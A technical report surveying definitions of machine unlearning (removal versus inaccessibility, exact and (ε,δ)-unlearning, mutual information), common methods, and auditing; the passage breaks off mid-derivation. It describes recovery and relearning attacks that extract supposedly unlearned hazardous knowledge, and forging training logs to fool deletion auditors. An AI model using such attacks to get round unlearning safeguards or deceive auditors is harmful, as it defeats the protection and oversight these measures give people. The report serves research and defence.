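# Removal versus inaccessibility: two definitions of machine unlearning

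## What is machine unlearning, and why do people mean two things by it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain data or knowledge. The data may be one person's medical records or the text of a novel; the knowledge may be how to handle a dangerous virus. Developers could usually achieve this by training a new model without the material, but training a large model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to change the existing one. They disagree about whether unlearning means removing every trace of the material from the model or only making sure that people cannot get it out.

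### Weights, training and the models to compare

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. A training program gives a language model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so it is large when the model predicted badly. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over the whole dataset. Pretraining is the first long run, mostly on text from the web. Finetuning trains an existing model further in the same way, on a smaller dataset.

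This process doesn't produce a list of facts. Whatever lets a model answer a question about a date is somewhere in its weights, mixed in with everything else. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, contrasts this with services that store user data in a structured way. Google could act on deletion requests by removing links from its index, but a neural network has no such index.

The *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the remaining terms. *TOFU* used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then finetuned smaller language models on all the pairs. A model finetuned this way is the original model, meaning the model before any unlearning. The hardest version of the task is to unlearn 20 of the authors. The 400 pairs about them are the forget set, and the 3,600 pairs about the other 180 are the retain set. An unlearning method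 takes the original model and the forget set, often with some retain data, and produces the unlearned model.

For comparison, Maini and colleagues also finetuned a model on the 180 authors alone. This is the retrained model, which other papers call the oracle, the retain model or the gold standard. Strictly, a retrained model is one trained from scratch without the forget set, but TOFU doesn't require repeating the pretraining because the pretraining text contained nothing about its fictitious authors.

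*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a retrained model may use similar examples to correctly predict a forget-set example it never saw, and that an unlearned model that matches the retrained one should then do so too.

A recovery attack is any attempt to make an unlearned model produce the content again. Some attacks only reword the question, while others require access to the weights. Of the latter, this report most often discusses the relearning attack, which finetunes the unlearned model on a small amount of data. The attacker's aids are everything the attacker uses besides the unlearned weights, such as data, target answers or a copy of the original model. Because these aids may contain the content, a careful experimenter runs the same attack on a control model that was never trained on the content.

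### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

The term dates from 2015. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang wanted systems that could drop a piece of data on request and then run "as if the data had never existed". Privacy was only one of their motives. An attacker can slip fake samples into the training data of a malware detector, and the detector has to forget them before anyone can rely on it again. They also describe a colleague who kept getting news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on his phone after a friend searched for it on his laptop, even though he had deleted the search.

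Cao and Yang saw retraining as the obvious way to make a model forget data, but a slow one. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed over a day to retrain without one polluted sample. They instead rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget a sample, one subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model, which took less than a second for Zozzle. Training a deep network doesn't reduce to a few such sums, because it takes many small steps, each depending on the ones before.

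Data-protection law then shaped the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though it was not written with neural networks in mind. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a cleverhans blog post by the researchers behind another early method, discusses what an organisation should do with its models once users ask for their data to be deleted. Each such request has a definite forget set, the records of the person who made it.

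Language models changed what people wanted to remove. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) was still about privacy, but it already described success in terms of extraction attacks, which try to make a model recite its training text. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned to dangerous knowledge. It uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and success meant that a model did worse on these questions while keeping its general abilities.

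When a model must forget a novel or a field of virology, the forget set is no longer given. Liu points out that the same information appears in news articles, casual messages and blog posts, and that a newspaper asking for the removal of its articles cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of them. Without a complete list, nobody can say exactly what the retrained model should leave out. Someone who invokes a deletion right also wants her data's influence undone, whereas a developer who fears misuse mostly wants to keep the content from the wrong people, and so focuses on what those people can do.

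### One word, two definitions

Removal means that the unlearned model's weights carry no trace of the data. Inaccessibility means that a specified class of attackers, with specified access and budget, cannot extract the content.

The first definition, removal, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, or tests whether the weights still depend on the fact in question. Neither test involves an attacker. The second, inaccessibility, means nothing until someone specifies the attackers, because a model may be safe from a user who types questions into a chat window but not from one who has the weights and can finetune them.

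In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want the term "reserved for dataset-defined deletion", meaning that the resulting model is exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Li and colleagues use the term in both senses within one introduction. They write that developers can use unlearning to "directly remove hazardous knowledge", and as evidence of robustness they report that this knowledge "cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks". (A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's internal values.) The first phrase claims removal, while the second reports that certain attacks failed, which supports inaccessibility against those attacks.

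Deeb and Roger (2024) write in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that earlier work uses "unlearning" for both "removing information and making it harder to access". *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides methods in nearly the same way. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge, while suppression-intended methods only restrict what the model outputs and accept that it may still encode the data.

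Suppression in this sense is the weakest grade of inaccessibility. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a series of levels. At the lowest, the model stops producing the content under standard prompts, which is enough against people who can only type such prompts. At the next level, the content is also weaker in the model's internal representations, though an attacker may still recover part of it.

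Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different distinction, which is easy to confuse with this one because the wording is similar. They use "untraining" for undoing the influence of the specific examples in a forget set, and "unlearning" for undoing a whole concept that those examples only illustrate. This distinction defines how much a model must forget, but not whether forgetting means that the information is absent from the weights or that an attacker can't reach it. That question applies to a single web page as much as to a whole subject.

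### Two models that fail the same question

Deeb and Roger illustrate removal with the fact that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Suppose the original model picks 1948 when given a choice between 1948 and 1949, and two different methods each produce an unlearned model from it, G and H. When asked for the year, both now reply that they do not know.

The fact is gone from G. Deeb and Roger have in mind a comparison with a world in which the WHO began in 1949 and every document in the training data gave that year. If training and unlearning in that world would lead to the same weights as in ours, apart from the ordinary randomness of training, then the weights contain nothing about which year is correct. In H the fact is only hidden, because unlearning has changed the route from the stored fact to the reply but not the fact itself. H's weights would have been different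 in the 1949 world, and somebody with the right tools could in principle read the year from the difference.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a theoretical and experimental paper from September 2026, describes one way a model like H can come about. It divides a language model into a backbone, which turns the input into internal values called hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns those values into words. If the decoder stops responding to the sensitive content, the output can carry almost no information about it. But the amount of information in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder cannot reduce it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows a similar separation in a far smaller network, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. Training pushes the output for one feature close to zero. The experiments then measure whether a small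 change can restore the readout and, separately, how much the feature still contributes inside the network. These turn out to be different outcomes. Such a small network is weak evidence about large language models, but it does show that a small output alone cannot establish whether a feature has been removed.

A user cannot tell G from H because she sees only their replies, which are the same. Maini and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model may simply abstain whenever a certain person comes up, which leaves it unclear whether the information is still there. Rewording the question can prove that the information was hidden, but not that it was removed. If H gives the year when she asks in French, she knows it was hidden. If twenty rewordings all fail, she may be talking to G, or she may be talking to H and another wording would work.

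One correct answer also proves little. If G had to choose between 1948 and 1949, it would have to guess, and would be right about half the time. A serious test therefore needs many facts of the same sort, none of which can be inferred from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess.

### Four common methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the usual unlearning methods for language models. It raises the model's loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it, in the hope of reversing the original training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* reported in 2022 that this made larger models forget chosen passages with little or no harm to their general performance. Later results were worse. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues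 (2024) ran it on TOFU and found what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's usefulness on other tasks quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the model to make answers less likely even after it has stopped giving them.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It raises the loss $L$ on the forget set $S_F$ while lowering it on the retain set $S_R$, by minimising

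$$-L(S_F) + \alpha\, L(S_R),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain data count. With $\alpha = 0$ it is gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy for the collapse. For each forget-set question $x$ with answer $y$, let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

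$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Working out the gradient shows that each example gets the same push as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a tenth as likely as before gets only about 18% of the push, and the pressure fades as $r$ goes to zero. As $\beta$ itself shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU data, when older methods were already struggling with a tenth.

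Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from the WMDP paper, changes a model's activations, which are the values its layers compute while processing an input. An early version of the paper calls its method CUT. RMU finetunes the model so that the activations in a few layers are disrupted when the input is hazardous text, but stay close to those of the original model when the input is harmless. This leaves the model with little usable information for answering questions about the hazardous subject.

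Researchers disagree about which definition these methods aim to meet. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression, based on what each method is meant to do. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihoods and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations. They accept none of these as unlearning proper, because none guarantees a match with the retrained model. Li and colleagues presented RMU as a way to remove knowledge. Yoon and colleagues are right about the lack of guarantees. None of the four training objectives includes the retrained model or an attacker, so whatever the designers intended, a low value of the objective establishes neither removal nor inaccessibility.

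## What does it mean for information to be gone from a model's weights?

Two runs of the same training program on the same data usually produce different weights, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. An unlearned model therefore has no single retrained model to match, so formal definitions of removal compare the probability distribution of weights that unlearning might produce with another distribution of weights.

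### The same distribution as retraining

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the whole dataset, $S_F$ the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set. Then $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(S_R)$ the retrained one. An unlearning method $U$ takes the original model, along with whatever data it needs, and returns the unlearned model, $U(A(D))$ for short. Exact unlearning means

$$U(A(D)) \overset{d}{=} A(S_R),$$

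where the $d$ indicates that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, set this condition for deleting a single data point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, still use it, now for a whole forget set.

Retraining from scratch always meets the condition, so the only difficulty is meeting it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did this for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a few groups, each with a centre that is the average of its points. One of their two algorithms rounds every centre to a point on a randomly shifted grid. Removing one record from a large group barely changes the average, so the rounded centre usually stays the same. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm checks whether removing the record would have changed any rounded centre during training,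 and whether the record was one of the random starting centres. If either is true, it retrains. Otherwise it keeps the centres and updates only its stored bookkeeping. Across six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion over 100 times more efficient on average. Most deletions leave the centres unchanged but are still exact, because training without the record would have produced the same centres.

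Exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset supports exact deletion, since it can publish the dataset again without the deleted record. Unlearning guarantees also differ in what they cover. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a distinction that Neel and colleagues drew in 2020 between perfect unlearning, where the guarantee covers everything the algorithm keeps internally, and imperfect unlearning, where it covers only the final output. A company that publishes clean weights but keeps the old ones on its server can achieve only imperfect unlearning.

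### A tolerance borrowed from differential privacy

For many standard models nobody knows an exact method other than retraining. The usual relaxation allows a small gap between the two distributions. Triantafillou and colleagues give it in a form that they credit to Neel and colleagues. A method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every collection $E$ of possible weights,

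$$\Pr[A(S_R) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D)) \in E] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D)) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S_R) \in E] + \delta.$$

$E$ can represent the set of weights that pass some test, such as whether the model gives "1948" a probability above one half. The number $\varepsilon$, which is zero or more, limits how much likelier a pass can be for one kind of model than for the other, to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. This factor is about 1.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.72 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The number $\delta$ is an extra allowance of probability for cases where this limit fails. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

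The definition needs both inequalities. Suppose that retraining produces weights in some collection $E$ half the time and unlearning never does, but that unlearning produces weights outside $E$ in the same proportions as retraining. Each outcome outside $E$ is then twice as likely after unlearning, which the second inequality permits at $\varepsilon = 1$. The first inequality fails because one half is greater than zero. Without it, this method would satisfy the definition, even though any weights in $E$ would prove that the model came from retraining.

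The allowance $\delta$ has to be very small. A method that retrains properly, but with probability $\delta$ returns the original model unchanged, satisfies both inequalities with $\varepsilon = 0$. At $\delta = 0.01$, one run in a hundred would remove nothing.

These inequalities come from differential privacy, an older guarantee about training itself. In its simplest form it requires that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example,

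$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[A(D) \in E]}{\Pr[A(D') \in E]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the weights by bounding the ratio between the probabilities of getting a given model with and without that example. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of bound to the probabilities of getting a given model by unlearning the example and by retraining without it. If training was differentially private, an operator can satisfy this definition for the removal of one example without changing the model. However, a model can allow exact removal without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and gives each new item the label of the closest one, so deleting an example from storage removes it completely. Guo and colleagues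 also note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, which is one reason to want unlearning as a separate operation.

Unlearned weights can be numerically close to retrained ones and still reveal that the deleted data was used. Guo and colleagues give an example. Take a linear model with one weight per feature, and training data in which the $i$-th example involves only the $i$-th feature and has the target value $i$. If training starts from zero, the $i$-th weight ends up away from zero only if the $i$-th example was in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.0001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero can tell that the example was in the data. Their own method for linear classifiers takes a correction step towards the retrained solution and uses random noise to hide the small error that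 remains. The noise has to be in the training loss from the beginning, so the developer must plan for deletion before training the model.

Requiring the guarantee to hold for "every dataset" is also demanding. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes this requirement, so the guarantee only has to hold for a set of datasets with a total probability of at least $1-\phi$. People whose records are in one of the remaining datasets may get no protection.

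$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning is useful against attackers because its guarantee still holds after any further processing, as Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Unseen Threat*. Any processing of the unlearned weights, including finetuning, gives a result within the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of what the same processing would give on a retrained model.

### Zero bits about the answer

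Deeb and Roger turn their comparison of the 1948 and 1949 worlds into a formula that doesn't mention the retrained model. Let $Y$ be the WHO's founding year, treated as random with even odds, and let $\theta$ be the original weights, which depend on $Y$. Unlearning has removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. For a fact with two equally likely answers, it equals one bit minus the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for somebody who has seen the weights. It is zero exactly when the unlearned weights have the same distribution in the 1948 world as in the 1949 world. So while exact unlearning compares the unlearned model with the retrained model within one world, Deeb and Roger compare unlearned models across two worlds.

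The two comparisons connect when the retain set is the same in both worlds, meaning that nothing in it reveals the year. The retrained model then has the same distribution in both, which I will write as $Q$. Call the distributions of the unlearned weights $P_{48}$ and $P_{49}$, and suppose that the method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning in both worlds with $\delta = 0$. For any collection $E$, the second inequality applied in the 1948 world and the first applied in the 1949 world give

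$$P_{48}(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(E) \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_{49}(E).$$

The same holds with the years exchanged, so any given weights are at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one world as in the other. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from even odds and then examines the weights can reach odds of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ to 1, so their best guess is right with probability at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$.

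| $\varepsilon$ | Largest likelihood ratio $e^{2\varepsilon}$ | Best guess is right at most | Information at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 403 | 99.8% | 0.98 bits |

These are ceilings, and a particular method may leak much less. But they show how quickly the guarantee weakens. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the weights are nearly useless to somebody who wants the year. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the guarantee no longer excludes a guess that is right seven times out of eight, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ it excludes almost nothing. If $\delta$ is above zero, the same argument gives

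$$P_{48}(E) \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_{49}(E) + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta,$$

and some rare weights may then reveal the year with certainty.

### A bound on what the weights can reveal

The calculation above covers a single fact. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, proved a bound that covers any attribute $Y$ of the forget set. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another,

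$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\right],$$

which is zero only when the two are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let $P_{S_F}$ be the distribution of the unlearned weights when the forget set is $S_F$, and let $Q$ be a reference distribution obtained without the forget set. Then

$$I(Y; U(\theta)) \le \mathbb{E}_{S_F}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{S_F}\,\|\,Q)\right].$$

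Each forget set that might have been in the data has its own $P_{S_F}$, and the mutual information between the weights and the forget set is the average divergence of these distributions from their overall mean. Any other reference distribution is further away on average, so using $Q$ can only raise the figure. The weights also can't carry more information about an attribute of the forget set than about the forget set itself. The proof assumes a fixed retain set, as the two-worlds calculation did, because the argument needs the same $Q$ for every possible forget set.

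If $\delta = 0$ and $Q$ is the distribution of the retrained model, the logarithm in the divergence never exceeds $\varepsilon$, so its average doesn't either. The bound then implies that the weights hold at most $\varepsilon$ nats of information about the whole forget set, however many facts it contains.

Golatkar and colleagues tried to measure their bound. In a toy problem, a logistic regression that had to forget one cluster of points, they could train 100 times with different seeds and compare the resulting distributions directly. After unlearning, the divergence was below 1 nat. Deep networks have too many weights for this. The experiments instead paired an original and a retrained network that shared a random seed, and added random noise to the weights of both. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, the divergence between the two is

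$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{original}} - w_{\text{retrained}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

More noise lowers the figure but damages the model. The sum also runs over all the weights, so small differences add up. A million weights that each differ by a tenth of $\sigma$ give 5,000 nats.

In experiments from 2019, a face classifier had to forget 100 photographs of one person. The upper bound on the information left in its weights was about 3,000 nats, and its error on new photographs rose from 10% to about 14%. For a network that had to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the bound was around 400,000 nats. These bounds don't show that this much information remained, but they are too loose to rule out much, since a yes/no fact carries at most 0.69 nats. The experiments also used one seed, while the theorem calls for an average over many.

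Guarantees for deep networks remain hard to obtain. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the theory behind $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning assumes that training has a unique best solution or settles into a unique long-run distribution, which may limit its use for complex models. They see more promise in comparing particular measurements of the two models, such as accuracy or relearning time. That is easier, but models that match on the chosen measurements could still differ on others.

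### Where the definitions come apart

Setting every weight to zero destroys a model, but it also removes all information about the WHO. The weights are zero in both worlds, so the mutual information is zero. No sensible training run ends with all weights at zero, so the result fails exact unlearning and also $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning for every $\delta$ below 1. The zeroed model does satisfy the definition of Golatkar and colleagues, because under that definition the experimenter can process the reference model too, and setting both models to zero makes them equal. They point out this loophole and address it by adding a second goal, a low loss on the retain set. Deeb and Roger also check separately that the model still performs well on other tasks. A definition that compares the result with an unprocessed retrained model needs no such addition, since it already requires the unlearned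 model to be about as useful as the retrained one.

A working model can also satisfy one definition and not the other. Suppose a developer retrains a model without the founding year, then finetunes it to answer questions about the year by saying that the item was deleted. If the developer would have done exactly the same had the year been 1949, the weights carry no information about the year. But a single question about it would distinguish this model from one that was only retrained.

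Golatkar and colleagues saw something like this when they tested one of their simpler methods, which gave the forgotten images random labels and trained the network on those. Afterwards the network was about as unsure of these images as a random guesser, whereas a retrained network was as confident as usual about many of them. Somebody could therefore identify the forgotten images by this unusual uncertainty. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

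The harm from a notice of deletion depends on what has to stay secret. The notice is harmless for the WHO's founding year, but for a patient in a medical dataset, it discloses that her record was there. If $Y$ stands for whether her record was in the data, the mutual information is not zero. The mutual-information condition protects only the chosen $Y$, while closeness to the retrained model covers every question about the forget set, including whether an example was in it.

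A model can also satisfy exact unlearning while the information remains in its weights. Suppose the forget set contains one web page with the founding year and the retain set contains another. The retrained model learns the year from the second page, so exact unlearning allows the unlearned model to know it too. The weights may still contain nearly the whole bit, as measured by mutual information. The formula cannot settle whether the second page belonged in the forget set, because that is a dispute about the reference model.

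The mutual-information definition requires facts that nobody can guess. In a face dataset, for example, anyone can infer that the deleted pictures probably showed two eyes without looking at the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore count only the information that the weights add to what the retain set reveals. Deeb and Roger instead restrict the questions to facts that can't be guessed. We can easily imagine a world where every document gives 1949 as the year of an event and all else is unchanged, but it is much harder to imagine one where a certain virus spreads differently and the rest of biology reads the same. If the retained textbooks differ between the worlds, so do the weights of a model that never saw the forget set, and an unlearning method could bring the mutual information to zero only by damaging what the model learned from those textbooks.

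### A property of procedures

All of these definitions describe what a procedure does over many possible runs or worlds, so none of them applies to a single file of weights. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that they speak of one set of weights as containing information, although information theory usually defines information only for quantities that vary. In the actual world, the WHO has one founding year and the file has one set of contents, so there is no distribution to compare.

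With the k-means algorithm, for example, the centres are identical before and after most deletions. An auditor who compared only the centres might conclude that the company had ignored the request, even though the deletion was exact. A company that had ignored the request would have the same centres, but unlike the first company, it would not have updated them if the record had affected them.

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models, but individual models from that distribution can still disagree. For example, two models retrained with different seeds can classify a borderline image differently. Hsu and colleagues' definition therefore doesn't support their claim that the unlearned and retrained models cannot disagree on any prediction when both parameters are zero. So a disagreement between one unlearned model and one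 retrained model is weak evidence of leftover information unless the experimenter knows how often two retrained models disagree.

To estimate these quantities, an experimenter has to supply the missing variation. One way is to repeat training and unlearning with many seeds, as Golatkar and colleagues did for their toy problem, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. Deeb and Roger's experiment, Retraining on T, uses many independent facts within one model, with each fact standing in for another possible world.

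## Which retrained model is the reference, and can anyone check the match?

Exact unlearning and $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning both compare the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forget set. This comparison has three problems: training on different data can produce the same weights, the result of training in several stages depends on their order, and a forget set may contain only a few of the examples that taught the model the unwanted material.

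### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company could claim to have unlearned an example without changing its model. They compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and only one is in the castle, the builder can return the spare to whichever friend asks and leave the castle unchanged. A dishonest builder could also paint blocks to look identical, then deny having used a friend's block.

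Something similar is possible with neural networks because each training step averages over a minibatch, a small group of examples $x_1,\dots,x_b$. From weights $w_t$ the step leads to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only the average gradient matters, so another minibatch with nearly the same average moves the weights to nearly the same place.

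Suppose an auditor asks for a training log that lists the weights after each step and the minibatch used to compute them. The auditor recomputes every step and accepts the log if each result is close enough to the recorded weights, allowing some tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The owner can then replace each minibatch that contains the deleted example with one that doesn't but has almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The recorded weights, including those of the final model, stay the same, but the log now describes a training run that never used the example.

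Large minibatches make forging easier. If the step for a single example has total variance $\sigma^2$ around its mean, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$, and the chance that it lands further than $r$ from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(br^2)$. With a large $b$, nearly all minibatches therefore give nearly the same step. The proof lets the owner choose $b$ freely and draw new examples without limit. It shows that almost every dataset is contained in a larger one that an entirely separate dataset can forge. This establishes that forgeries exist, but not that a particular company could find one for its own data.

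The 2021 experiments used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They forged each step that included a chosen example by sampling minibatches without it and keeping the one whose step landed closest to the recorded weights. With minibatches of 1,000, the error was about $10^{-6}$. The learning rate was 0.01, so one example in such a minibatch moves the weights by only $10^{-5}$ times the length of its gradient. An error of $10^{-6}$ is therefore as large as the entire contribution of an example whose gradient has length 0.1, and a forged log could pass the auditor's tolerance without reproducing what the deleted example did. One pass over the 60,000 images takes 60 steps, so an owner who tries more than 60 substitutes for each forged step also uses more computation than retraining would.

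Later work has made forging look harder. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites one study that found exact forging unrealistic under a fixed-point model of arithmetic, and another that found forging difficult and detectable in practice. But Thudi and colleagues' objection to the definition doesn't depend on forging being easy. They conclude that if training with an example and training without it can produce the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights whether the model has unlearned that example.

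### Possible weights and probable weights

This conclusion is correct for a definition that accepts any weights that some run without the forget set could have produced. $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning is stricter, because it compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce the weights. Suppose training produces weights in some collection $E$ in one run in ten with the example and one run in a thousand without it. Both kinds of training can produce these weights, but an owner who does nothing violates the stricter definition for every $\varepsilon$ below $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ (with $\delta = 0$). Doing nothing is acceptable only if the two distributions are nearly the same, in which case the example had little effect to remove.

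Thudi and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They point out that forging can match whole distributions if the owner may also change how often training draws each minibatch. For example, when two original minibatches share a substitute, training can draw that substitute with their combined probability. But this changes the training algorithm. The definition's $A(S_R)$ is the ordinary algorithm applied to the retain set, whereas the forged version draws minibatches by a rule worked out from the deleted data.

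So the definition still holds, but an auditor can't determine a distribution from one file of weights or one log. Thudi and colleagues rightly conclude that unlearning is a claim about a procedure. The procedure must be able to remove an example's effect, and the owner must provide evidence of having run it. This applies even to methods with a mathematical guarantee, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't show that a company used it.

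Such evidence is hard to provide because, although verifiable computation can prove that a calculation used certain data, an owner could first find the substitute minibatches and then honestly run the calculation on them. Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors may also need to control where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. It defines forging as a game that a cheater wins by finding a minibatch that contains no deleted data and has a gradient within a given error of the original minibatch's gradient, and it aims for proofs that resist such forging.

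### Running the procedure many times

An auditor who can run the training and unlearning code can test the match more directly. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) starts with a pool of candidate batches. Each run adds a random half of them to the training data and then applies the unlearning method to that half. The model never sees the other half. The auditor guesses from the unlearned model alone which batches it was trained on. If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, the guesses would be right half the time. Guesses that are reliably better than that give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, by the reasoning in the two-worlds calculation for the WHO's founding year.

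On a small image classifier, gradient ascent followed by finetuning on the retain set had an $\varepsilon$ of at least 79.5, at 95% confidence. A method based on second derivatives of the loss did worse, with at least 142.5. The proof for that method assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. These figures cover the whole forget set, so slight evidence about each of thousands of images can add up to a large number, but they are still far too high for any useful guarantee. On a small model of Shakespeare's text, though, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

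For a certified method that clips the weights and adds noise, the audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was close to zero, even when the method's guarantee was only $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is effectively no guarantee. Either the method worked far better than guaranteed or the audit missed something. The audit could not have given a high bound here because it used only six batches, which can be split equally in only 20 ways. By the paper's formula, correct guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2. In a linear regression certified at $\varepsilon = 100$, two versions of the audit gave lower bounds of only 1.05 and 2.33. A low bound from this audit therefore doesn't confirm that unlearning worked, though a high one can refute a claim that it did.

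The audit also requires dozens of training runs, which few people could afford for a large language model. Compute was already a concern at the first NeurIPS unlearning competition. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, scored the competition's entries by a formal notion of unlearning. The ranking of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of the test, which suggests that versions needing less compute may be good enough for ranking.

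*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical independence test on the model's outputs. A model that passes this test and meets a requirement to stay useful also satisfies a form of approximate unlearning. Outputs are easier to test than weights, but a model can keep a fact out of its outputs while still storing it in its weights.

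### When training comes in stages

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example pretraining, then instruction-following, then safety training. Changing the order of the stages produces a different model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that what it calls local methods therefore cannot match the retrained model in general. Local methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, use only gradients computed on the forget set. They get no information about the order of training, so they apply the same rule to every model.

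Yu and colleagues require the unlearned and retrained models to make similar predictions, which is a weaker requirement than matching the distribution of weights. Retrain equivalence holds if the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a test set is at most some tolerance $\tau$.

Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples and two training datasets, $A$ and $B$. Each stage fits one dataset while keeping the weights $\theta$ near their previous values, by minimising

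$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2.$$

Training on $A$ and then $B$ gives one model, and the reverse order almost always gives another. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget-set examples, with inputs $X_U$ and targets $y_U$. Each step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^{\top}\left(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\right).$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets, so the difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights follows

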